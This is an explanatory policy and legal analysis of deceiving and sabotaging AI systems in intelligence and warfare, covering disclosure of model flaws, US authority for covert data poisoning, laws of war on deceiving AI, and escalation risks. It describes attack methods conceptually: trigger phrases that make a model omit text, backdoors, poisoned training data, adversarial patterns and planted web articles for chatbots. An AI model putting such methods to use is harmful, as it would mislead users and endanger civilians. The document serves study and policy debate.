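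Outsiders can see little of the results. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so a decision to keep a flaw secret can be reversed. The intelligence community does not collect figures on how many of the 39 were patched. The law, available on GovInfo, requires the number of flaws submitted for review to go to Congress in a classified report, so the public can't calculate what share the government kept secret. Agencies can also withhold some flaws from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

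### Flaws that have no patch

The charter covers "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include an AI model. But a flaw qualifies only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The public already knows that altered pictures can fool image classifiers, so that general weakness wouldn't qualify. A phrase that makes a particular language model leave out part of a report might qualify. It is less clear whether a new method for finding such phrases would, though the method would be worth far more than any one phrase.

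AI flaws are also matters of degree. A phrase might trick one version of a model in 20% of attempts and the next version in 2%. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) makes the related point that a problem in a machine-learning model, unlike an ordinary software flaw, has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Officials would have to decide how often a trick must work to count as a vulnerability.

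The largest difference is that the process is designed for flaws that the vendor will patch. Lohn warns that developers often can't patch machine-learning flaws as they do software flaws, and CSET's *Securing AI* predicts slower, imperfect fixes that leave more of the work to users. Users may have to add another sensor, filter inputs or stop relying on the model for certain tasks. The charter's option of giving protective advice without revealing the flaw may therefore suit AI better than the standard notice to a vendor.

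The vendor may not be ready to receive a notice either. Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy on vulnerability reports, while only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies most often excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, argues that individual models mostly don't belong in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and runs them. If that view prevails, there may be no obvious place to report a flaw in a model's parameters.

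### One model on both sides

Suppose an American company releases an open-weight model. The U.S. Army adapts it to summarise intelligence reports, a rival's army does the same, and hospitals use it for patient records. An American agency then finds a phrase that makes the model leave out the paragraph that follows it. The charter already allows most of the choices below.

| Choice | The government's own systems | Hospitals | Use against the rival |
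|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | Exposed | Exposed | Possible until the rival changes its model or learns of the flaw |
| Filter the phrase on government systems only | Partly protected | Exposed | Possible unless the filter leaks |
| Give users protective advice without the details | Partly protected | Partly protected | At risk, because the advice may hint at the flaw |
| Tell the developer | Better protected after an update | Better protected after an update | Weaker, because the rival can download the update |
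| Publish everything | Can respond at once | Can respond, but so can criminals | Weakest, though the rival may not be able to fix it |

The quiet filter has to be installed on many machines, and any administrator who reads it will learn the phrase. It also doesn't help the hospitals.

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let B be the benefit of using the flaw and u the chance that it will still work when the agency needs it. Let H be the harm if someone else uses it against the agency's own side, r the chance that this will happen, and e the share of that harm that disclosure would prevent. Keeping the secret makes sense only if

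u · B > r · e · H

If the phrase has a 50% chance of working on the rival's adapted version, and the rival has a 50% chance of still using the model in two years, u is 0.25. If another attacker has a 20% chance each year of finding and using the phrase, r is 0.36 over the two years. With a perfect patch (e = 1), the benefit would have to be at least 1.44 times the harm to justify secrecy. If disclosure prevents only half the harm (e = 0.5), the benefit would have to be at least 0.72 times the harm.

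An agency therefore has less reason to disclose a flaw that nobody can fully fix, and publishing it could alert attackers who hadn't found it. But the rival can't fully fix it either, so the agency loses less by disclosing it than it would with ordinary software. The formula leaves this out, so it favours secrecy somewhat too much.

Keeping a flaw in DeepSeek secret would expose fewer of the government's own systems, because Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using it, as The Cipher Brief reported. American companies and allied governments may still use DeepSeek, and similar models may share the flaw. But the developer is a Chinese company whose models the Chinese military wants, so warning it could help that military as much as anyone.

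### Arguments for keeping and disclosing flaws

The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure destroys useful tools. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) includes this quotation about the process: "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities." Lohn thinks attacks on rivals' machine learning could work well and might discourage them from fielding worrying AI weapons.

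Even so, Lohn concludes that the benefits of offensive use often don't outweigh the drawbacks. The United States could instead set an example of restraint, and attacks might alienate the researchers who build AI and the public who depend on it. A more practical objection is that keeping a flaw secret protects nobody once someone steals the secret, as happened with the lost hacking tools. If the model is open-weight, a rival can search the same parameters for the flaw without stealing anything.

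These arguments depend heavily on who uses the model. If only the rival uses it, as with a closed military system, disclosure protects hardly anyone at home, so the charter's main reason for disclosure mostly no longer applies. If the model is widely used in the agency's own country, there is a strong case for at least giving protective advice. The decision is hard for foreign open-weight models with many civilian users, because the agency may be unable to warn those users without also warning the rival.

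Recent policy mostly concerns software flaws that AI finds, rather than flaws in AI itself. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with the NSA's director among its members, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure, had criticized the order for not explaining how flaws found by machines would reach defenders.

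The proposals that do cover AI flaws are aimed at companies and outside researchers. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* recommends an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a reported problem is real. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) recommends that systems for sharing vulnerabilities include poisoning and evasion. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. They also wanted the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. None of these proposals would require an intelligence agency to submit a flaw in a model for review.

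Extending the VEP to models would probably require new review procedures as well as a change to the charter's wording. Reviewers would need to test each flaw on the models the government itself uses, including adapted ones, and review it again whenever the government or the rival changed models. They would also need a rule for flaws in foreign models that have no trustworthy vendor.

### The NSA's two roles

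The NSA defends American systems, breaks into foreign ones, and runs the VEP's secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. After hacking tools leaked in 2016, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver said in eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* that the agency's wish to exploit systems conflicts with its mission to protect them.

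One argument for keeping attack and defense in the same agency is that people who attack models know best what defenders should look for. But the NSA's work on AI security depends on companies telling it about their models. A company can't tell from the public figures whether the NSA has kept a flaw in one of its models secret, because the published count covers only the flaws the government disclosed.

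## Who may order such operations, and what does the law allow?

An agency that keeps a flaw secret still needs legal authority to use it. In the United States, that authority depends largely on who carries out the operation, why, and whether the government intends to hide its role.

A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. Secretly corrupting a rival army's targeting software would closely fit that definition. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, part of Title 50, only the president can authorise covert action, and must do so by issuing a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part, and it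 can't approve something that has already happened. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

The president normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. The president must then explain in writing why access is limited, and every 180 days must either explain again or let the full committees see the finding.

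The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. This could matter for LLM grooming, because if the CIA planted false articles for a rival's chatbots to repeat, American chatbots that search the same web might repeat them too. But the ban depends on intent, so it doesn't clearly cover accidental spillover.

The definition of covert action has exceptions. One covers activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so an agency could probably steal a model's parameters to study them without a finding, although it would still have to tell the committees about significant intelligence activities. This exception would not cover using the parameters to sabotage the model. Another exception covers "traditional" military activities.

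### The military route

No statute defines traditional military activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) cites a congressional report that describes them as activities under an American military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, in an operation where the American role is or will be acknowledged. Painting a tank or setting out decoys in a war clearly qualifies.

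Until 2018, the Pentagon had trouble getting approval for secret cyber operations because officials disagreed over whether they needed a finding. Congress then changed Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, so that a clandestine military cyber operation counts as a traditional military activity. Such an operation may be part of a plan in anticipation of hostilities, a defence against attacks, or support for "information related capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include deception. It can also take place where there is no fighting.

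| | Covert action (Title 50) | Clandestine military cyber operation (Title 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a finding | The president or the defense secretary |
| Who is told | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | The defense committees |
| When | Normally before the action begins | In a quarterly briefing, or within 48 hours afterwards if the operation is "sensitive" |

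"Sensitive" operations include many that are meant to have a substantial effect on a country the United States isn't openly fighting. Congress learns of even these operations only after they have taken place. For poisoning, that may be too late to matter, because others may already have copied the poisoned data.

The choice of route also affects which committees can object. In 2009 a House report criticized the Pentagon for applying the label "preparation of the environment" to activities only slightly connected to a distant, theoretical operation, which kept those activities from the intelligence committees. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the 48-hour rule does not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional war. Poisoning data years before a war would probably be such an operation.

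The same poisoned pictures could therefore require different approvals depending on how they are delivered. A military unit that altered a rival's training data over a network might need only the defense secretary's permission. If officers recruited a foreign engineer to do it, they would probably need a finding, according to a Senate committee report that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The committee did not regard secretly recruiting foreigners to support a possible military operation as "routine" support. But no statute defines that term, and Section 394 also covers "associated preparatory actions", so a government lawyer might argue that no finding is needed.

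A presidential memorandum of August 2026 allows vetted private companies to spy on or disrupt the computer systems of foreign criminal networks once two government directors have approved the operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). The directors cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. A company might use this programme to manipulate a ransomware gang's AI agents, but the programme is aimed at criminals, not rival states.

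### Conti's case for covert poisoning

In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer, published the Lieber Institute article that proposes poisoning adversaries' military AI as covert action. Conti was a graduate student at the Army's law school, and the proposal is his own, not official policy.

Conti argues that poisoning takes few resources for the attacker but many for the victim, who has to check large amounts of data to find it. It could also weaken an enemy before a war starts. A rival's drones might misidentify American vehicles, or its officers might lose faith in the software and go back to slower human decisions. Conti thinks a compromised engineer would be most likely to succeed, but he calls this the hardest and riskiest method. He also suggests backdoors and small distortions added over time as alternatives.

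Some of his support for this is weak. To show that the United States could reach into foreign laboratories, he cites the fact that more than 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to America stay after they graduate. But those who stay are not working in Chinese laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of access to those laboratories.

Conti chooses Title 50, with a presidential finding and notice to Congress, and has the Defense Department supply technical help. His precedent is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which the military carried out under Title 50. He does not discuss Section 394, which might let the military conduct the purely digital version without a finding. But using a recruited insider, as he prefers, fits Title 50 for the reason the Senate committee gave.

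The law of armed conflict doesn't bind an operation in peacetime, but Conti would have planners follow three of its principles anyway:

- Distinction means aiming only at military objectives, so planners would poison a model that finds vehicles and leave civilian systems alone.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Conti would therefore design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations.
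- Necessity requires a concrete military advantage. Here Conti is careful to promise only that poisoning may make errors more likely, not that it will ensure them.

Conti concedes several risks. Rivals are developing defences and could poison American models in return, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival might also keep using a corrupted system, kill civilians with it and blame the United States. Poisoning could also erode trust in AI worldwide. Conti still thinks that protecting American troops justifies poisoning, given legal oversight.

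But his list of benefits includes "misfires" by the enemy's weapons, which conflicts with his safeguards because a weapon that misfires may hit civilians. A version of his plan that made drones overlook American tanks would be much easier to defend than one that made them shoot at the wrong targets.

### Harm far from the target

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, raises a different objection in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), published on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. White mentions Conti's article but does not rebut it point by point, and discusses international law, while Conti mostly discusses American law.

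White compares data poisoning with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel. Contaminated fuel does its damage soon and affects few civilians, but poisoned data may be in a dataset that armies, hospitals and aid agencies share. It may cause harm much later, through software that acts without a person checking it, and may be impossible to remove completely.

Conti's narrow triggers partly address this, since a hospital's model will probably never see a mark painted on American tanks. But they can't limit the damage from poisoning that has no trigger, such as thousands of mislabelled pictures. A spy service could limit that damage by poisoning only a closed military collection, but this would probably require the insider whom Conti considers hardest to obtain.

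White's claim that poisoned data "rarely stays confined" to one military system is also broader than the evidence, because he gives no example of poisoned data spreading from an army to civilians. An army's labelled drone footage is unlikely to end up in a hospital. His objection is much stronger for public web text and open-weight models, which anyone can use.

The delay is a bigger problem for Conti. To apply proportionality, planners have to estimate how many civilians an operation may harm. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, gives the example of poison that makes a weapon system more aggressive. The owner will first use the system a month later and will decide how. Kwik thinks the harm is probably too abstract to foresee, so demanding a proportionality calculation would be unreasonable. Conti would have planners make such a calculation for systems that might not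 be used in combat for years.

White's main point is that the law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict has begun. If poison planted in peacetime kills people in a later war, the deaths do not bring the original act under that law. White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which principles of humanity still protect people where written rules don't. White acknowledges that most lawyers think the clause also applies only in armed conflict. Even if it applied in peacetime, it would give a reason for restraint but no detailed rules.

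### Peacetime rules between states

A presidential finding settles only whether an operation is legal under American law. The covert-action law bars a finding from authorising a breach of the Constitution or of any statute, but it doesn't mention international law.

In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully poison Chinese AI data in peacetime. They stress that they are not recommending it. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Corn and Jensen think poisoning would probably not amount to force. An operation that did would be hard to justify, because they think China's AI research is very unlikely to give the United States a right of self-defence.

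A state breaks the rule against intervention if it uses coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. A state's choice of military software seems to be such a matter, so the dispute is mostly about whether poisoning is coercive. According to Corn and Jensen, that depends on the intended result, and poisoning may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right. But secret sabotage doesn't pressure the victim into a decision, because the victim doesn't know about it. It might still deprive the victim of control over its own armed forces. There is little state practice to settle the point.

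Corn and Jensen conclude that a carefully designed operation could avoid both prohibitions and that international law would not otherwise forbid it. This conclusion depends on there being no separate rule protecting sovereignty, which governments dispute. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that international law contained no such rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. But France said in 2019 that a cyber operation that penetrates its systems or has effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty.

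Under the French view, breaking into a Chinese laboratory's network to alter its data would probably be unlawful even if nobody was hurt or coerced. It is less clear how that view would apply to false material that an agency posts on a website in its own country and that Chinese engineers later download themselves.

### A tank that AI reads as a truck

The rules are more settled in wartime. Humanitarian law has no rule specifically for weapons that contain AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026), so lawyers apply the general rules. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

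The protocol permits ruses, meaning deceptions that break no other rule, such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that belief. Faking a surrender and then opening fire is the standard example. Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that even one instance can permanently damage the chance of humanitarian exchange between enemies.

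Suppose an army paints a pattern on a tank that makes the enemy's drone report it as a truck. This is a lawful ruse, because being a truck gives a vehicle no legal protection, and an army may attack the other side's military trucks. The tank's crew is even allowed to open fire while the drone ignores them.

The answer could change if the drone's software reports a "civilian truck". The protocol lists pretending to be a civilian in order to kill, injure or capture an adversary as an example of perfidy. The hypothetical enemy in the former CIA official's article, whose vehicles a drone classifies as civilian infrastructure, would therefore be in more legal danger than one whose vehicles the drone doesn't detect. But the army that painted the tank may not know which label the software produces, because it sees only that the drones don't attack. Kwik thinks this would make it harder to prove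 that the army intended to abuse legal protection.

### A tank that AI reads as an ambulance

If an army paints a red cross on a tank or broadcasts a recognised medical signal, it is misusing a protected sign, which is illegal even if the tank only drives away. If the crew uses the deception to kill enemy soldiers, this is perfidy, and it makes little difference that the enemy used software to read the sign.

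The disputed case is a pattern that means nothing to a person but makes the software report an ambulance. The protocol's rule applies to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and software has no beliefs. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, since a machine only executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy would be stronger if an operator saw the false label and cancelled a strike because of it.

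Two years later Kwik joined White and Dora Velenczei, a doctoral researcher at Monash University, in arguing that the existing ban covers machines. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026) describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and the defenders hold their fire until it launches drones that kill some of them. The three lawyers argue that the defenders relied on the signal in practice, because their system held back for the reason the law requires.

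They also argue that under the opposite rule, an army that carefully trained its software to spare ambulances would be easier to attack than one that did not, so armies would have a reason to make their software ignore medical signs. This is a good argument for the broader reading, though it supports the claim that the law should cover machines more strongly than the claim that the treaty's drafters meant it to.

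If the tank with the disguised pattern only escapes, it has not killed, injured or captured anyone by deception, so the ban on perfidious killing does not apply. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it harmful because it undermines real protection.

Intent is harder to establish when no person designed the deception. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* considers AI agents that defend computer networks. Such an agent could learn to make its servers look like the Red Cross's because law-abiding attackers then leave them alone. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception and leave this question open.

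### Whether corrupting data is an attack

The army that launches an attack has the heaviest legal duties. It must confirm that the target is military, refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Lawyers therefore need to know whether poisoning a dataset or putting a deceptive pattern in front of a camera counts as an attack.

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and lawyers now usually judge an operation by its consequences. Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) describes the test in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by international experts. A cyber operation is an attack if someone can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would also count a loss of function as damage if repairing it required new physical parts.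 An owner can usually repair a poisoned model by retraining or replacing the software, so under that test the poisoning alone would probably not be an attack, though its effects on weapons might make it one. The test in the Pentagon's manual is instead whether the operation's effects would count as a use of force if caused by physical means.

Experts also disagree about whether data is an "object", which matters because the law protects civilian objects from attack. Bombing the data centre that stores an army's training pictures would clearly be an attack on an object. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data centre becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Most of the Tallinn experts thought the data itself was not an object because it is intangible. The International Committee of the Red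 Cross has objected that letting armies freely tamper with essential civilian data would be hard to reconcile with the law's purpose.

The disagreement over whether data is an object could decide which rules apply to a dataset that an army and a hospital share. If the data is an object, its military use may make it a lawful target, but the attacker has to weigh the harm to the hospital. If it is not, only the consequences for people and physical things count.

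Kwik offers a more practical test based on what the deceiver intends and can foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Is the deceiver launching an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| Waste shots on anything else | Yes, if harm to people or objects is foreseeable |
| Make random errors | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
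| Ignore real targets | Usually no, though a broad definition of "attack" might include serious cases |

The tank disguised as a truck belongs in the last row. The disguise makes the enemy's weapon less violent, so even if it counted as an attack, it would add little danger for civilians. Kwik considers backdoors the most likely to count as attacks because the deceiver can choose when the error happens, and ordinary poisoning less likely because of the long delay. A deceiver who controls a trigger can also take precautions, such as waiting until few civilians are nearby.

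### Who answers for the dead

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical massacre. A country, Alpha, guards an occupied town with AI sentry guns. Its enemy, Beta, has toy turtles handed out at the market. A pattern on their shells makes the guns mistake them for rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers. The turtle is based on a real one that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 2017, which Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90% confidence.

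Ordinarily, the side that fires is the attacker. If a ruse makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still responsible for taking precautions. But if a hacker seizes a weapon and fires it, the hacker becomes the attacker. The turtle case falls somewhere between these two, because Beta never controlled the guns but did cause them to fire at the villagers. Under Kwik's test, Beta attacked the civilians through Alpha's guns.

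Experts disagree more when the deceiver only foresees the deaths. Under the Oslo Manual of 2020, an expert statement of the law, a hacker with partial control of a weapon is responsible for violence he directs at a chosen target or for indiscriminate fire he intends. If he only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the duties of an attacker seem to stay with its owner. Kwik would shift them to the deceiver here too, because the owner may have no way to detect the deception before people die.

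Kwik's rule would protect civilians better when a pattern is invisible to people, but if it applied to deceiving people as well as AI, some traditional deceptions could count as attacks. In the Second World War, British false reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik uses this as an example of redirecting an enemy's fire without caring what it hits instead. Under the broader rule, Britain might count as having attacked its own citizens' homes. Kwik limits the rule to AI, so its fairness depends on whether deceiving AI is harder for the victim to detect than deceiving people.

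Each side remains responsible even if the other is the attacker. Alpha would still have to monitor its guns and stop using them if they behaved strangely. Legal experts on a panel summarised in Articles of War agreed that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is acting in unintended ways, including because of poisoning. A commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about, but an undetectable trigger would make it hard to show that he should have known.

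The question is even harder when a human decision comes between the deception and the strike. If a poisoned language model recommends a strike and an officer approves it, Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice and whether the deceiver could foresee that he would, and the law has not settled these questions.

In practice, investigators may not reach these questions, because the army that owns the weapon usually controls the evidence and, after killing civilians, would have a motive to blame sabotage. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical evidence, since a backdoor that produces one precise error is unlikely to be accidental. But TrojAI's researchers found that trojans can arise naturally and look much like planted ones, so outside investigators would need the model, its training data and the weapon's records to test the army's claim.

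## Could deceiving an adversary's AI cause or widen a war?

A government whose AI fails during a crisis may have only hours to respond, but investigators might need months to determine whether anyone sabotaged it. The government could therefore attack a country that had done nothing, or one that had deceived the AI only to hide a few trucks. There is no public case in which deceiving an AI system started or widened a war, so the concern is based on reasoning, expert scenarios and one near miss.

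Two studies from 2026 address the question directly. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND Europe carried out for the British Foreign Office and published on 29 September, used five scenarios to explore how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. Rivals have strategic stability when neither has much reason to strike first, especially with nuclear weapons. The other study is Kunertova's, from March, for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist.

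### A false alarm that officials act on

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) described the near miss, which happened during the war with Iran that spring. U.S. forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and they made plans to intercept it.

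According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a summary of the CNN story, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion as a formal report for the military. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's role. The second use of AI probably made the mistake harder to notice, because it put a chatbot's guess into the same format as a finding that analysts had checked.

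CNN's story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other outlets repeated CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. Homeland Security News Wire says the ship was carrying the components to Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. None of these accounts alleges that anyone deceived the chatbot.

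One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious crisis, but the two governments might still have settled it without fighting.

Similar errors could become more common as analysts produce more reports. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to work faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Suppose analysts write 10,000 reports a year on possible weapons shipments, a chatbot invents a dangerous cargo in one report in 1,000, and reviewers catch 95% of these errors. One false report then gets through every two years. If AI lets the analysts write five times as many reports, and the busier reviewers catch only 80% of the errors, ten get through every year.

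A deceiver could cause errors like these deliberately. A third country that wanted the United States and China to clash might forge a cargo list from which the chatbot would draw a false conclusion. This scenario is an inference from how the error arose, but RAND Europe warns that non-state groups will also be able to attack AI, which would make it harder to work out who was responsible.

Automated systems on both sides could also react to each other. An opinion article in IEEE Spectrum compares this with "flash crashes", in which trading programs triggered one another's sales and share prices collapsed. Markets now have rules to contain such crashes, including trading halts, but two hostile armies have no authority above them that can make both pause. If one army's AI mistook an exercise for an attack and the army raised its alert level, the other army's AI might detect the change and recommend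 doing the same.

### Malfunction or attack

Officials who know that their AI has failed still have to find out why. The cause may be an ordinary fault, an enemy's sabotage, or a natural trojan, which is an accidental weakness that can look like a planted one. RAND Europe concludes that this ambiguity and the difficulty of identifying an attacker create opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust.

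Officials' judgments about why an AI system failed will depend heavily on what they already expect. Suppose ordinary faults disable an AI surveillance system on 2% of days. In quiet times, a rival sabotages it on 0.1% of days, so any given failure has about a 5% chance of involving sabotage. Now suppose a crisis begins, and commanders believe that the rival would sabotage the system on 5% of days if it were preparing to attack. They would now put the chance that the same failure involved sabotage at about 72%. If they are wrong, and the true rate of sabotage is still 0.1%, they will blame the rival for many accidental failures.

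The opposite mistake, overlooking real sabotage, is more likely in peacetime, when technicians have good reason to assume that a failure is accidental. Their government may then go into a crisis believing that its drones and sensors work, and refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted. If it discovers the sabotage during the crisis, it may take this as a sign that an attack is about to begin, even if the rival planted the backdoor years earlier only as a precaution.

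An attacker can also exploit the ambiguity. Kunertova expects states to describe attacks by their own AI as accidents or a "loss of control", and advises NATO not to move its red lines in response.

### Lost confidence in warning systems

Fear of deception can be destabilising even if nobody has deceived an AI system. RAND Europe found that if others merely perceive British AI as vulnerable, British defence becomes less credible to adversaries and allies. An adversary might be more willing to take risks, and an ally might doubt that Britain could help it.

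A state that distrusts its warning systems also has to decide how much evidence to require before it acts. Suppose it has two independent sensors, each of which detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Real attacks detected if the rival silences one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.01% | None |
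| Either sensor is enough | 99% | About 2% | 90% |

A commander who fears that the rival will hide an attack has a reason to trust a warning from either sensor alone, but this produces about 200 times as many false alarms as waiting for both. A commander who fears a fake attack has a reason to wait for both, but the rival can then hide a real attack by silencing one sensor. A state can avoid this choice if it can safely wait, for example because its forces would survive a first strike.

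In a paper on AI and nuclear escalation, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that even non-nuclear uses of military AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide. It also warns that an AI recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a leader towards acting.

### Interference that reaches nuclear command by accident

Nuclear forces depend on command, control and communications systems to detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit their orders. Some of the satellites, radars and networks in these systems may also serve conventional forces. RAND Europe calls this overlap "entanglement" and finds that it increases the risk that an attack on a conventional system will accidentally hit a nuclear one.

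A country might use one AI model to sort signals from heat-sensing satellites that both track rocket artillery on a battlefield and watch for nuclear missiles. An enemy that wanted to protect its artillery could poison the model so that it overlooks a certain type of rocket, but the change could also make the model less reliable at detecting missiles. If the country discovered the tampering, it would see that someone had interfered with its nuclear warning system, and it would have no way to confirm that the enemy was interested only in artillery.

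The enemy might not know that the model was also used for nuclear warning, because states keep the design of their nuclear warning systems secret. Homeland Security News Wire similarly warns about data poisoning in general that an intelligence service may intend only to fool a targeting system, but the corrupted data can harm civilians and potentially cause escalation.

Spying could cause the same misunderstanding. An agency that enters a network to copy a model's parameters may look like it is preparing to sabotage the model, since both need the same access. The danger depends partly on what else the owner can rely on. The American think tank CNAS (2025) says one factor in nuclear risk is the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure. A warning system with separate sensors and people who can read the raw signals would give its owner less reason to panic.

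### How far the two studies agree

Kunertova drew on published documents, interviews, and an off-the-record workshop in Washington, and then developed future scenarios. The workshop's policy experts and scholars considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region, in which many AI-enabled drones struck quickly and lethally. They discussed seven possible responses and ranked them by how escalatory they seemed.

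| Response | The workshop's judgement |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare | Usually first, often together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers | Second line of response |
| Economic sanctions | A medium-term tool |
| A nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Least likely and most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

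The ranking seems to reflect both how dangerous each response is and how useful it would be. For instance, the participants set sanctions aside because they work slowly, not because they would provoke the enemy. The participants were also choosing how to stop an attack that used AI, not judging how a government would react to sabotage of its own AI. Their willingness to use electronic warfare, which includes feeding false signals to sensors, suggests that they considered such deception fairly safe once an enemy had attacked, but it doesn't show that they would accept it in peacetime.

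Kunertova concludes that military AI is not escalatory in itself. The choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more, although AI's speed and opacity can increase the risk of accidental escalation. She cites earlier wargaming research in which attacks on large drones were less likely to escalate than attacks on crewed aircraft. By that reasoning, a pattern that makes a drone overlook a tank should provoke the drone's owner much less than one that makes it fire on the owner's troops.

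She sees AI's weaknesses as familiar cyber risks. In the future she considers most plausible, careful security and reliable power supplies keep them manageable. In a less likely but more dangerous future, autonomous weapons react to each other too fast for people to intervene, and states come to regard nuclear electromagnetic weapons as a legitimate response to AI. In a third, AI gives armies no decisive advantage, but leaders believe exaggerated claims about it and rush unfinished systems into service.

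RAND Europe sounds more worried, and urges governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability, not only a technical problem. The two positions are compatible, because a familiar kind of break-in can do much more harm when commanders depend on the system. Kunertova herself writes that an attack on AI essential to a unit's operations may justify a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyberattacks. Both studies also warn that the difficulty of telling sabotage from malfunction could lead to miscalculation, and recommend fallback systems.

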